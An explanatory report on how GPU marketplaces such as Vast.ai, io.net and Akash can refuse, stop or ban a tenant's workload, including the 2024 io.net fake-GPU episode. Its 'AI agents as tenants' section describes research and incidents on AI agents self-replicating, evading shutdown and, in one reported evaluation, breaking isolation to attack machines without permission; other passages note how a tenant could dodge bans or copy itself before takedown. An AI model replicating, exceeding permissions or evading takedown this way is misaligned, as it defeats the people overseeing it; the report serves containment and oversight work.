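# How the companies behind decentralized GPU marketplaces can refuse a workload

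## What a GPU marketplace does and where a job can be refused

A GPU marketplace is an online service through which owners of graphics processors (GPUs) rent them to other people, whereas an ordinary cloud company rents out machines in its own data centres. GPUs were first made for drawing images, and they now also do most of the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The owners, called hosts, range from data-centre firms with hundreds of GPUs to individuals with a gaming computer at home. The customers, called tenants, choose machines by price, location and type of chip.

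Vast.ai, io.net, Render Network and Akash Network are four GPU marketplaces. Some of them describe themselves as decentralized, meaning roughly that no single party is in charge, but each has a company or foundation behind it that runs some mix of accounts, listings, job placement and billing. This report calls that company or foundation the market operator. Whether the operator can refuse a particular tenant, and what happens to the tenant's program if it does, depends on who controls each stage of a job.

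### One job from start to finish

First, the host installs the marketplace's software on their machine, sets a price and specifies how long the machine will stay available. The software reports the machine's hardware to the marketplace, which then adds a listing that tenants can find by searching.

The tenant then opens an account and pays. She may register with the market operator by email and pay by card, or she may pay from a wallet on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement and that accepts a transaction only if the right secret key has signed it. A tenant who keeps that key and signs her own transactions is a self-custodial tenant. Some operators offer a managed wallet, in which the tenant pays by card and the operator holds the keys. An operator may also collect and check identity documents, a practice that banks call "know your customer" (KYC).

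On some marketplaces the tenant then picks a machine from the listings, and on others the operator's software picks one for her. Akash runs an auction. The tenant posts an order to the blockchain with the resources she wants and the most she will pay. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* says the order stays open for about five minutes and hosts' bids typically arrive within two. When she accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease, an agreement that lets her use that host's machine at the bid price.

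The tenant's program travels as a container, a package that holds the program with everything it needs and isolates it from whatever else is running on the machine. The command to start it can come from a control server, a computer run by the market operator that sends start and stop commands to hosts' machines. On Akash, the tenant sends the instructions (the "manifest") straight to the host over a connection authenticated with her own credential, as Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes. Anyone can see on the blockchain that a lease exists, but the manifest is never put there, so the host is better placed than the public to find out what is running under the lease.

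The host earns money for as long as the container runs. Tenants commonly pay in advance. On Akash, the deposit sits in escrow, and the host receives a payment from it with every new block of the ledger, about every six seconds. Akash Network gives the example of a machine that costs about 6 dollars an hour, or 144 dollars a day. The smallest deposit, about 5 dollars, would keep that machine running for about 50 minutes.

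The lease ends when the tenant closes it, the host closes it (which Akash Network describes as rare), or the escrow reaches zero, which stops the containers at once. If either party closes the lease early, the tenant gets the unspent deposit back.

### Five places where someone can refuse

A point of refusal is a party that can in practice deny or end service to a specific tenant, however the marketplace describes itself. Such a party can act at five stages in the life of a job.

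The most familiar place to refuse a job is the account. Whoever runs the login system can suspend an account or decline to open one. A tenant with a self-custodial wallet may have no account to suspend, since the wallet is only a pair of keys she generated herself.

The operator can refuse a host at the listing stage by removing or hiding the host's machine. This affects the tenant only indirectly, because she can rent a different machine. It matters most when the host is part of the problem, for instance when one person is both host and tenant.

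A job can be refused when it is being matched with a machine. If the operator's software does the matching, a single rule can block a tenant from every machine on the marketplace. In an auction, each host refuses separately by not bidding, so the job can still run if one host is willing to take it.

People who ask whether a job "can be shut down" usually mean stopping the running container. The host can always do this, if necessary by unplugging the machine. Akash Network also explains how hosts can use ordinary commands to list the leases on their machines, match each workload to the tenant's blockchain address, and close the bid behind it. An operator can stop the container only if hosts' machines accept commands from its control server, or if it can close the lease in the tenant's name.

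The last point where a job can be refused is payment, when a card company, a bank or the operator's billing system can decline the tenant's money. This works slowly on any marketplace where tenants pay in advance. If the tenant in the Akash example had deposited a week's rent, about $1,000, her program could keep running for up to seven days after all further payments were refused.

These refusals can keep a new job from starting, stop a job that is already running, or keep the tenant from coming back under another name. Reports that a company "blocked" or "banned" someone often leave unclear which of these it achieved.

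| Place of refusal | New job | Job already running | The tenant's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Blocks jobs through that login | Leaves it running, unless the operator also sends a stop command | Blocks it only if the operator recognises the same person behind a new login |
| Listing | Blocks jobs on that machine, from every tenant | Often leaves it running until the lease ends | No effect |
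| Matching | Blocks it wherever the refusing party does the pairing | No effect | Blocks it only while the refusing party can recognise the tenant |
| Running container | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Payment | Blocks it if the tenant has no other way to pay | Stops it when the prepaid money runs out | Lasts until the tenant finds another card or wallet |

No single row achieves all three. The most easily missed difference is between stopping a job and preventing the tenant from returning. When an Akash host closes a lease, that lease is permanently closed, but the tenant gets her unspent deposit back. Going by Akash Network's typical timings (up to two minutes for bids and up to one for the containers to start), she could be running on another host's machine a few minutes later. The first host can do nothing more, and the person who asked him to act has gained very little unless someone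 else refuses too.

### Who holds the credential?

A company can actually refuse a job at a given point only if it holds the credential that performs the action. A credential is whatever makes a computer accept a command, such as an administrator's password, an access token or a secret key. A marketplace operator can stop a container if it holds the credential for doing so, but if only the host holds that credential, the operator can only ask the host to stop it.

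A marketplace company may be able to stop a workload even if it owns none of the hardware. In a hypothetical marketplace, three hundred people in forty countries each own one machine and install the same software. The software starts and stops containers on orders from one control server, and it checks each order against a key that belongs to one company. An employee with access to that key can stop a tenant's program on every machine within a minute or so, without asking any of the owners.

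If each machine instead takes commands only from its own host, and a lease closes only when the tenant or the host signs, the company can no longer stop anything by itself, even though the same three hundred people own the same machines. Someone who wants a program stopped must then identify every host running a copy and get each one's cooperation, whereas in the first arrangement he needed only the company's.

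The test must be applied to each action separately, because an organization may hold the credentials for some actions and not others. An operator might control every login but have no control over running containers. Terms of service are weak evidence either way. A clause that lets the company terminate any job at its discretion is of little use if its servers have no command to do so, and some companies disclaim all control even though their engineers can log in to hosts' machines.

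Credentials can also change hands. If hosts' machines install updates automatically, whoever signs the updates could probably add a stop command that does not exist today. Adding one would be slower and more drastic than using an existing command, but it could be an option for an operator under pressure.

### AI agents as tenants

All of this matters for ordinary abuse, such as password cracking or fraud. It now also matters because the tenant might be an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks by itself, running without authorization from anyone accountable for it.

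In this scenario, an AI agent rents computing power, copies itself onto it, and uses the copies to rent more. *Self-replication* has a fairly settled meaning in this literature. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the surrounding code and the environment in which they run. In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, set out what it called the rogue replication threat model. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

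Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, have since worked the idea out in stages, and their stages fit the places of refusal closely. An agent that can hold and spend money becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its operating costs. Even then it has a weak spot, because it still runs on a particular host or through an account tied to an identity, and shutting that down disables it however much money it has. To escape that dependence the agent must treat each machine as disposable. Qu and colleagues express the condition for persistence as a race:

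λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies appear and the right side the rate at which someone removes them. Stopping containers raises the right side. Blocking new jobs, and keeping a known tenant from returning, lower the left. An operator that stops ten copies a day while the same tenant opens twelve new leases is losing, and it might do better to spend the effort on the account or the matching. (The inequality covers all the places where copies run, so one marketplace influences only its own share of both rates.)

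Qu and colleagues also expect such agents to rely on services that accept cryptocurrency, since an agent has no legal identity to show a bank. If they are right, the self-custodial tenant is the case to worry about, and a marketplace can't refuse that tenant's jobs using checks that depend on cards or identity documents.

The fullest government evidence on AI replication comes from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It covers 11 tasks from AISI's replication benchmark, including passing KYC checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. AISI said models were still "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete many steps in sequence without being detected, and that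 it had no evidence of models attempting replication spontaneously.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* repeated both caveats, but gave trouble accessing new computing resources as one reason for the first. UK AISI's own breakdown is more worrying for marketplaces, because it found models strongest at simplified versions of obtaining money and compute, and an agent obtaining compute is the one a marketplace operator would meet as a customer. Models were weaker at installing themselves on the new machine and keeping access to it.

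Those results describe models from 2025, and more recent evidence is mixed. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation found a shared channel, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They ran code on machines they had no permission to use, but according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will exceed their permissions than that they can support themselves as paying tenants.

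In May 2026 Air and colleagues reported that models could, when instructed, copy a working AI system onto deliberately vulnerable test machines, and that the copies could sometimes repeat the process. The researchers supplied the machines, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could get past a marketplace's account or payment checks. It does support their point that nobody can contain such an agent by acting in only one place, because every copy has to be disabled.

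Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", their least conclusive grade. Their review includes two studies of it, which point in opposite directions, and covers systems only up to mid-2025. Funding is another reason to doubt that agents could replicate on their own. Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long, and cite a 2025 benchmark in which agents completed 2.5% of freelance projects in the reported settings. That figure is old for this field, and an agent with a human backer would not need an income at first.

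Copies of a model can also spread without renting GPUs. On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could copy themselves onto poorly secured household devices, such as television boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that the small models managed parts of the process but struggled to complete it, while some larger ones completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic warned that such a replicator would have no central switch-off point. A marketplace operator has no credentials for a stranger's television box, so it can refuse only the copies that rent through its marketplace.

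## How Vast.ai and io.net control accounts, machines and payments

At Vast.ai, a tenant starts and ends a job by sending a request to the company's servers, and the company's billing system automatically stops a tenant's jobs when their money runs out. io.net seems to work similarly, but this is less certain because most of the technical evidence comes from an outside rating page.

### The company a Vast.ai tenant deals with

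Vast.ai Inc. is a conventional American company. Someone writing on its behalf in the forum thread *Vast.ai* described it as a small Delaware corporation, also registered in California, with a US business bank account. Its *Data Processing Agreement*, the contract for handling customers' personal data under European law, lists a Los Angeles address.

That agreement is part of Vast.ai's terms of service and is between the customer and Vast.ai Inc. A customer in Berlin who rents a machine in Czechia therefore has a contract with a company in Los Angeles. She also leases that one machine from its host under what Vast.ai calls a rental contract. Hosts join under a separate hosting agreement.

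Any right Vast.ai has to suspend a tenant would be in its terms of service, and any right to expel a host would be in its hosting agreement. Such a clause would establish whether Vast.ai may refuse someone without breaching its contract with them, but not whether its software can end a running job.

### How a machine enters the listings and drops out of them

A Vast.ai host needs a separate account from any he uses as a tenant, and the sign-up steps in *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* include an identity check. He then sets up the machine with Linux and GPU drivers, opens network ports on his router and installs the company's hosting software.

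The software keeps running in the background and detects faults. It also seems to need regular contact with Vast.ai. When a machine shows up as offline, the company asks the host to check whether the machine can reach the internet and look up the address of vast.ai (*machine offline*).

The host sets the price, the minimum number of GPUs per rental and the offer's end date. Vast.ai controls how easily tenants find the offer, mainly through verification, a status that depends on the machine's reliability, hardware and measured speed. In *understanding verification*, Vast.ai describes the process as fully automated, using proprietary algorithms that also take supply and demand into account. Search results leave out unverified machines unless the tenant changes a setting. Even a verified machine may be hard to find, because a search shows only a small part of the more than 10,000 listings, in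 a partly random order.

A machine loses its verified status automatically when the hosting software detects an error. According to *verification stages*, it gets the status back after the host fixes the problem, and most error messages clear within one or two hours of the fix.

De-verification makes a machine less visible, but tenants can still rent it by searching for machines of any status. A program that rents machines for itself would probably search by typed command, where asking for unverified machines takes one extra term. The same goes for a host who wants to rent his own machine.

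Unlisting goes further, since it removes every offer for the machine. Hosts can unlist their own machines with a Vast.ai command. The listings are on Vast.ai's servers, so its staff can probably do the same. But unlisting blocks only new leases. If a tenant rents on 5 January under an offer that ends on 31 March, she keeps the machine until 31 March, even if the host unlists it on 20 January.

Vast.ai claims in *Security and Compliance at Vast AI* to check the ownership, identity and source of funds of the data centres that list machines with it. But Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Vast.ai shows tenants and outsiders each data centre's ID number and country, but not its owner's name. Their test machine was in Czechia, and they could only guess at the data centre's owner by looking up the machine's internet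 address.

An investigator tracing an attack or a runaway program back to a Vast.ai machine may be able to identify the machine's network from its internet address. The investigator will almost certainly need Vast.ai to find out which tenant was using the machine at the time.

### Starting and ending a job

Vast.ai calls the tenant's container an instance. (A few instances are virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, but most of what follows applies to them too.) To create one, the tenant picks an offer and sends Vast.ai a request with her API key, a secret string that identifies her account. The request turns the offer into a lease, and the container starts on the host's machine. She can then log in to it directly.

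The tenant ends the job in the same way, by sending a request to Vast.ai's own server. Vast.ai's *destroy instance* gives the exact request, which includes the instance number and the tenant's key. It permanently deletes the instance and all its data, and the host doesn't have to approve it. The command *vastai destroy instance* does the same thing as the "DESTROY" button on the website.

The commands listed in *Vast.ai Documentation* show how the company's server interacts with the machine. When a tenant reboots an instance, the system "executes docker stop/start commands on the host machine". Docker is the software that runs the containers. Another command stops and removes the container, then builds a new one. A third fetches logs from the container and the hosting software. If a tenant adds a new login key to her account, the system automatically adds it to all her current instances.

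Hosts' machines accept commands from Vast.ai's control server. The tenant's key only identifies her to the company, whose system then sends the machine its commands.

Account holders use these commands on their own instances, which doesn't establish whether Vast.ai's staff can use them on somebody else's. But the company's systems already stop containers against a tenant's wishes in at least two situations. They stop a tenant's containers when her balance reaches zero. They also pause interruptible instances, a cheaper kind of rental in which tenants bid for the same machine, when another tenant bids more or pays the full "on-demand" price.

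Stopping a container because the tenant is running something dangerous takes the same technical work as stopping it because the money ran out. Vast.ai can therefore very probably end a chosen tenant's running job, although this is an inference from how the system behaves, and the company hasn't described doing it. How quickly it would do so is harder to infer, because that depends on whether the employee who reads the complaint has a tool for ending jobs and on who has to approve its use.

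(The bidding system also gives outsiders a crude lever. Anyone who knows which machine an interruptible instance is on could pause it by outbidding the tenant. The pause would last only as long as they kept paying, and the tenant could bid higher or rent a different machine.)

### Stopping is different from destroying

A stopped instance loses its GPUs, but its data stays on the host's disk. Vast.ai explains in *Billing* that the tenant can still copy that data off the machine. If the tenant is an AI agent, the data may include its weights and code, which are all it needs to restart elsewhere. Destroying the instance prevents the copying but also deletes the logs and files an investigator would want to see.

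Someone who asks Vast.ai to act should therefore say which of the two they want. The best order is probably to stop the instance, lock the tenant out of the account and the machine, preserve a copy of the data, and only then destroy the original. Other copies may still exist, because Vast.ai lets tenants schedule automatic backups to outside storage services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and destroying an instance doesn't delete those backups.

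Vast.ai also has a "serverless" service, in which the tenant describes the program and sets limits on how many copies may run. Vast.ai's software then finds machines and starts or destroys copies as demand rises and falls. Because the company, not the tenant, chooses the machines, it could refuse the tenant at that stage as well.

It also means that stopping one copy may accomplish nothing, because the software can replace it. Qu and colleagues describe a race between new copies and takedowns, and here Vast.ai's own system would be supplying the new copies. The company would have to delete the tenant's endpoint (the entry that makes the system keep copies running) and then check that the existing copies were gone.

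The host can also stop a container, but Vast.ai gives him good reasons not to. He has promised to keep the machine available until the lease ends, and restarting it during a lease lowers the reliability score that helps him find customers. Hosts have no established way to message tenants, but if a host follows Vast.ai's procedure for unplanned maintenance, the system sends the tenant a notice to save her work. This helps ordinary tenants, but if the tenant is a program, it could use the time to copy itself to another machine. A host who discovers such a program would do better to contact the company first, or to disconnect the machine without scheduling maintenance.

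| Event on Vast.ai | Who or what causes it | Running container | Data on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-verification | The company's automated checks | Keeps running | Stays |
| Unlisting | The host, and probably the company | Keeps running until the lease ends | Stays until then |
| Higher bid, for interruptible instances only | Another tenant | Pauses | Stays |
| Zero balance | The company's billing system | Stops | Stays for a while; the company may then delete it |
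| "Destroy" command | The tenant, and probably the company | Ends | Lost for good |
| Disconnecting the machine from power | The host | Stops | Stays on the host's disk |

### How money enters and leaves a Vast.ai account

Tenants buy credits before they rent anything. They can pay by card through the payment company Stripe, or in cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com. Nanos and colleagues also listed Coinbase, but Vast.ai now treats its Coinbase option as a legacy method.

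A tenant who pays Vast.ai in cryptocurrency may hold the keys to her own coins, but once she has paid, she only has a balance in the company's records, so she isn't self-custodial in the way an Akash tenant can be. However she pays, she needs Vast.ai's servers to rent a machine. BitPay or Crypto.com, the companies that handle cryptocurrency payments, could also decline hers.

Vast.ai updates balances every few seconds and stops a tenant's instances when her balance reaches zero. If she has saved a card, the company charges it periodically to cover the debt, and she can usually resume where she left off. If she hasn't, the company destroys her instances and stored data after a short grace period, which is longer for tenants who have been spending more. So a tenant who uses only cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues expect AI agents to do, is in a weaker position on Vast.ai than one with a credit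 card.

Refusing new payments is a slow way to stop a workload, as on Akash, because the tenant can keep spending an existing balance. At 2 dollars an hour, a balance of 2,000 dollars keeps one GPU running for almost six weeks. Some tenants have paid much further ahead, because Vast.ai gives a discount, typically up to 40%, to those who deposit months of rent for a particular instance.

Vast.ai may be able to use its billing system to stop a tenant's instances more quickly by refunding her unspent credits. Tenants can request such refunds through the chat on the company's website, so somebody there can presumably reduce a balance. If the company refunded all her credits, the billing system would probably stop her instances shortly afterwards. Staff would have to switch off automatic billing first, or the system would top up the balance from her card. This roundabout method might not affect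 money already committed to one instance, but it relies only on things Vast.ai is known to do.

A Vast.ai tenant who expects the company to block her account can also transfer her credits to another user. She has to know that user's email address, and nobody can reverse the transfer. If the company then blocks only her first account, she may already have the balance in a second. But transfers appear in the account's transaction history, so they could help the company find linked accounts.

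A refusal costs some tenants more on Vast.ai than on Akash, where a tenant gets her unspent deposit back when a lease closes early. Vast.ai can usually refund credits bought by card, but it doesn't refund credits bought with cryptocurrency. An agent that paid with cryptocurrency might therefore lose its remaining credits and need new money before starting again.

### Recognising a tenant who comes back

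To ban a tenant permanently, Vast.ai must recognise her when she opens another account. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company may collect names, addresses, telephone numbers, payment details and internet addresses, and may examine personal information to find "users using multiple user IDs or aliases".

How well a marketplace can block a tenant depends on how much the tenant has revealed. Vast.ai doesn't require users to provide personal information, although some features may not work without it. Hosts go through an identity check, but a tenant seems to need little more than an email address and a way to pay. A blocked tenant who returns with a new email address, wallet and internet connection might look like a new customer.

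Vast.ai has some records that are harder to fake consistently. It logs the IP addresses each account has connected from. It also logs changes to account information so that it can investigate fraud, and it may keep some details after a tenant asks it to delete them.

When the company blocks an account, it should also check any connected accounts. A program can open accounts without anyone filling in a form, because one command creates either a subaccount or a separate account. Tenants can also belong to teams that share money and machines.

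Under its *Privacy Policy*, Vast.ai may give personal information to the authorities in response to a subpoena, a court order, or just a request for help from the police or another public body. It may also choose to object to an order. The policy also allows it to disclose information to investigate fraud or other wrongdoing. These rules cover information about tenants and don't commit the company to stopping a tenant's job.

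Vast.ai says in its privacy policy that it may collect card numbers, but says on its billing page that they go straight to Stripe and that it never sees or stores them. An investigator who needs a card number will probably have to ask Stripe.

Two provisions of Vast.ai's data processing agreement could complicate an investigation. If the law requires Vast.ai to use a customer's personal data in a way the customer hasn't instructed, the company must tell the customer first, unless the law forbids it. The agreement defines the applicable law as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so it is unclear whether this requirement would cover an American subpoena. A customer can also demand, within 30 days of the end of service, that Vast.ai delete the data. The company then has 90 days to delete everything the law doesn't require it to keep, so evidence could be lost if nobody asks early for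 it to be preserved.

### If Vast.ai's servers went down

The hosts own the hardware, pay for the electricity and set the prices. They are also responsible for physical security, and Vast.ai warns in its *Security FAQ* that this ranges from the extensive protection of a top-grade data centre to the less formal arrangements of individual hosts. None of this lets a host or tenant use the marketplace without the company.

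If Vast.ai's servers went down, nobody could search for machines, sign new leases or use the commands for stopping an instance. Existing containers are on the hosts' machines, so they would probably keep running unless the hosting software shuts them down when it loses contact with the company. Tenants could usually still connect to them directly. A court or regulator that wanted to end one tenant's job would therefore want Vast.ai's servers to stay on, because they provide the easiest way to stop it.

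### io.net

In a 2024 version of its *Privacy Policy*, io.net calls itself a "GPU Cloud computing DePIN site". DePIN stands for decentralized physical infrastructure network, which is roughly a network where many independent owners supply the equipment, usually in return for crypto tokens. But the policy belongs to a corporation, io.net, inc., which may collect users' names, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers and job titles. io.net also has a foundation with its own chair.

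The most detailed account of how io.net divides up control comes from ownyourmind.pages.dev, a website that scores crypto projects on decentralization. It credits io.net with a dispersed supply of hardware, more than 327,000 verified GPUs in over 138 countries. The GPU count deserves some caution, because io.net's own systems did the verifying and the company had to remove a large number of fake machines in April 2024. Despite the dispersed hardware, the site gives io.net only 10 out of 20 points for infrastructure, on the grounds that the whole layer connecting tenants to machines is centralized.

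By that account, io.net's servers schedule jobs, verify machines and assemble clusters, which are groups of machines that work together for one tenant. They also run io.net's "Proof of Work", which tests whether a machine has the GPU it reports and has little to do with Bitcoin's proof of work. The servers use ordinary software for large web services: a program that receives requests, a PostgreSQL database that stores records, a queue that passes messages between programs, and Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers on many machines.

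If this is accurate, io.net could refuse a tenant on every machine at once by declining to schedule her jobs. It could remove a machine by changing its entry in the database. It could probably also end a running job, since whoever starts containers through Kubernetes can normally delete them too. This last power is the least certain, because io.net may give up control of a cluster when it hands it over to the tenant.

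The question is harder to settle from outside because the worker client, the program that hosts install, is closed source, according to the same website. Hosts can't easily check which commands it accepts, and they may not be the only ones who can stop a job on their machines.

All of this comes from an unofficial rating page, so the details need confirming with io.net before anyone relies on them. It is consistent with what happened in April 2024, when io.net removed fake machines from its list, which it could hardly have done without controlling that list. But that episode involved hosts, so it is much weaker evidence about io.net's power over a tenant whose job is already running.

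The rating page also claims that the compute network stops if io.net's servers go down. This could mean only that nobody can start new jobs, or that running containers stop as well. If the worker client shuts containers down whenever it loses contact with the servers, io.net could stop a job by disconnecting the machine it runs on. If the client leaves them running, an outage at io.net would have the same effect as one at Vast.ai.

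io.net's token, IO, is on the Solana blockchain, which doesn't depend on io.net's servers. During an outage, people could still hold the token and send it to each other. That wouldn't be enough to keep the marketplace going. Someone has to work out how much each host has earned, and a blockchain can't tell from a token transfer whether a GPU in somebody's garage did the work. If io.net's servers verify the machines, as the rating page claims, any payment that depends on verification would have to wait for them.

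The website gives io.net 2 out of 20 for governance. It finds no system for token holders to vote or make proposals, and says that the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the chair of the foundation make all the decisions. This probably helps someone with an urgent complaint, because they would have to persuade only a few named people, who wouldn't need to wait for a vote.

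## How io.net removed fake GPUs in April 2024

In April 2024 io.net cut off a large number of machines that its website had been counting as GPUs. Many were spoofed GPUs, which are listed on a marketplace as real hardware but are missing or misdescribed. The company acted across its whole marketplace within days, but it was removing hosts that it had its own reasons to want gone. The episode therefore does not necessarily show that io.net could remove a dangerous tenant as quickly.

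### Why people faked GPUs

io.net planned to issue its crypto token, IO, at the end of April. Until then it ran a rewards programme in which hosts collected points while their machines were connected. Each host would later receive tokens in proportion to their share of all the points, a giveaway known as an airdrop. The company would stop counting on 25 April, in what it called a snapshot.

A host could earn points without having any customers. io.net's strategy chief, who goes by Hushky, compared hosts to ride-share drivers who get a basic rate for being on the road and more when somebody hires them (AlphaGrowth, *IO.net's Quest to Build the Largest Decentralized Cloud Network*, 2024, transcript of a conversation on 9 May).

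A spoofed GPU therefore only had to look switched on. Someone who made one computer look like a hundred would collect a hundred machines' points, reducing the rewards left for honest hosts. If 10,000 real machines were sharing the rewards and an attacker added 10,000 fakes with the same scores, every honest host would get half the reward they had expected. Pretending to be many participants is called a Sybil attack.

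Fakes could also go unnoticed because so few machines had any work. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes Hushky as saying that io.net served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If a compute hour means one GPU working for one hour, even 90,000 of them would keep only 125 GPUs busy for a month. At the time, the company claimed to have more than 500,000 GPUs and CPUs (ordinary processors).

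### Heavy jobs and timed blocks

Reports of fakes had appeared by 3 April. Notes on the site IO Content Hub from a company Q&A that day mention a recent incident with a "fake worker", io.net's term for a connected machine being "worker". The team had started sending fast, heavy jobs to the machines it suspected. A machine with no processing power behind it couldn't finish the job, and the company quickly banned it.

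A timed job is a much better test than asking a machine what it is, because only real hardware can finish the job in the time allowed. But the company has to suspect a machine before sending it the job. And if the company tests machines one at a time, someone with a single real GPU might be able to use it to answer for several fakes.

io.net also blocked workers for fixed periods. IO Content Hub's *Worker related questions*, which dates from 24 April, warns that hosts who open new workers instead of waiting out a block will face a penalty. So the company already had trouble with people who came straight back.

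### The surge of 18 April

Ahmad Shadid, io.net's founder and chief executive, later said connections had grown exponentially since the company launched its fundraising and rewards programme in March. According to CryptoRank, he said the new machines had looked normal at first. They joined clusters without trouble and sent valid heartbeats, the regular signals a server uses to check that a machine is still on.

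Chainspot has the longest quotations from Shadid's account. The team had begun to suspect that groups were spoofing workers when users reported people selling "virtualized GPUs" for this purpose. Shadid said the reports confirmed the suspicion and revealed the scale of the abuse.

Then about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect. Shadid wrote on 28 April that this had happened ten days earlier, which gives 18 April. The date fits ABMedia's Chinese-language report *io.net回應攻擊事件*, which says io.net stressed on 18 April that it would exclude virtual GPUs.

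The company's public message was less consistent. On 19 April, a day after the surge, io.net told Korean users that its 500,000 connected GPUs and CPUs were an achievement, already half of what it had hoped to reach in five years, according to session notes in IO Content Hub (2024). It attributed recent connection problems to an unprecedented number of new machines and said it was upgrading its systems to support up to a million. Its chief executive would soon describe the surge, at least in part, as an attack.

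Blocking the fakes took several rounds. In a post quoted in Uzmancoin's *io.net CEO confirms network spoofing attack*, Shadid said his team removed devices and closed off one method while the attackers found others.

### The alert of 25 April and the forced update

On 25 April, the day of the snapshot, io.net had a second problem. Somebody was changing the records that described its hosts' machines.

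According to Coinlive's summary of Shadid's explanation, attackers could match device IDs to user IDs, and they used this to make unauthorized changes through the service that handles device records. He said the changes affected what the website displayed but not access to the GPUs. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that the attackers used leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's explorer, the public page that lists its hardware.

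The surge and the altered records had a similar cause. io.net's servers accepted statements about machines without checking well enough who had sent them or whether they were true. Knowing a device ID, like knowing a bank account number, shouldn't be enough to change anything. The server should also require a secret that only the owner has.

Shadid said the company responded with several security patches and a "new security model". ABMedia reports that the measures included a firewall, and that some hosts had to restart their machines and update io.net's software before they could rejoin. Until they did, their machines couldn't reach the service that recorded whether a machine was online.

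io.net also seems to have given hosts a new way to log in at about this time. Its later documentation, *Overview*, describes a token that a machine must present before io.net will accept it. In May 2025 the company warned that older tokens could be expiring after 365 days, so hosts were probably using them by about May 2024. The token was plausibly part of the new security model, although the documentation doesn't connect it to the attack.

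A forced update removes every machine from the network until its owner brings it back, so the company doesn't have to find the fakes, as it does with tests. This is quick and works well against people who have abandoned their fakes or can't log in properly, but it also shuts out honest hosts who are asleep or on holiday. The problem was worse because the update coincided with the snapshot, and ABMedia says it affected some genuine hosts' rewards.

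### Why the dates disagree

Shadid's post about the attack is dated 28 April, but Coinlive dates the post to 27 April and ABMedia to 29 April. Its title refers to the "4/27 Incident", which probably explains some of the confusion and is apparently why CryptoRank dates the attack itself to 27 April.

The attack can't be dated to a single day. The company knew about fake workers by 3 April, the surge came on about 18 April, and executives reported the altered records on 25 April. Shadid wrote on 28 April that the company had spent "the last 120 hours" expelling attackers, which would mean that effort began on 23 April.

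*Worker related questions* says the company was postponing the snapshot, while notes of the 24 April session in IO Content Hub say the date would stay 25 April and the company would eliminate some workers when it took the snapshot. io.net later confirmed that it took the snapshot on 25 April.

### How many GPUs were fake?

ABMedia reports that active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000. The drop of 590,000 includes genuine machines whose owners hadn't yet restarted and updated, so the drop alone doesn't reveal how many connections were fake. For example, if 40,000 of the original connections were real and 30,000 of those hadn't yet been updated, the count would still have fallen to 10,000, but the number of fakes would have been 560,000.

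The figure of 1.8 million can't settle it either. It comes from the company itself and counts attempts to connect. One machine may have tried repeatedly under different names, and some of the fakes may never have connected.

Shadid also said, according to Protos, that io.net first identified 120,000 machines as verified, then found that attackers had manipulated that number too, and settled on about 12,000 GPUs that were active, real and usable in clusters. If that is right, many fake or unusable machines had passed whatever check io.net used to verify them.

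The loudest critic was Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive. On 27 April he posted four different answers to the question of how many GPUs io.net had, all taken from io.net's own pages. *The real number of GPUs in io.net is a mystery?* (rargulati and Shkreli, 2024) gives his argument that the real number was 320, which was how many he could rent. He said that the explorer listed every GPU as free, and that a free GPU nobody could rent didn't exist. Launchy's *IO.net Drama* reports that he also accused the company of claiming 1.7 million GPUs at one point, which is suspiciously close to the 1.8 million fakes.

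Cryptonary's *AI + DePIN* (2024), a report for crypto investors, recommended io.net in March partly because of its 30,885 GPUs. By June it had concluded that the company originally reported an incorrect number.

| Date in 2024 | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30,885 | Listed GPUs | io.net's listing, via Cryptonary |
| 18 April | About 1.8 million | Fake GPUs trying to connect | Shadid |
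| 19 April | Over 500,000 | Connected GPUs and CPUs | io.net |
| 27 April | 564,306 | Headline total | io.net's pages, read by Shkreli |
| 27 April | 69,415 | Unclear; Shkreli called it inexplicable | io.net's pages, read by Shkreli |
| 27 April | 11,107 | GPUs on the explorer | Shkreli's hand count |
| 27 April | 7,648 | GPUs shown when trying to start a job | io.net's pages, read by Shkreli |
| 28 April | About 12,000 | Real, active GPUs usable in clusters | Shadid, via Protos |
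| Late April | 600,000, then 10,000 | Active GPU connections | ABMedia |
| 10 June | 817,992 | Devices connected in the past 30 days | io.net's explorer, via Cryptonary |
| 10 June | 117,343 | Devices that passed a test run every six hours | io.net's explorer, via Cryptonary |
| 10 June | 19,578 | Tested devices that tenants could use | io.net's explorer, via Cryptonary |

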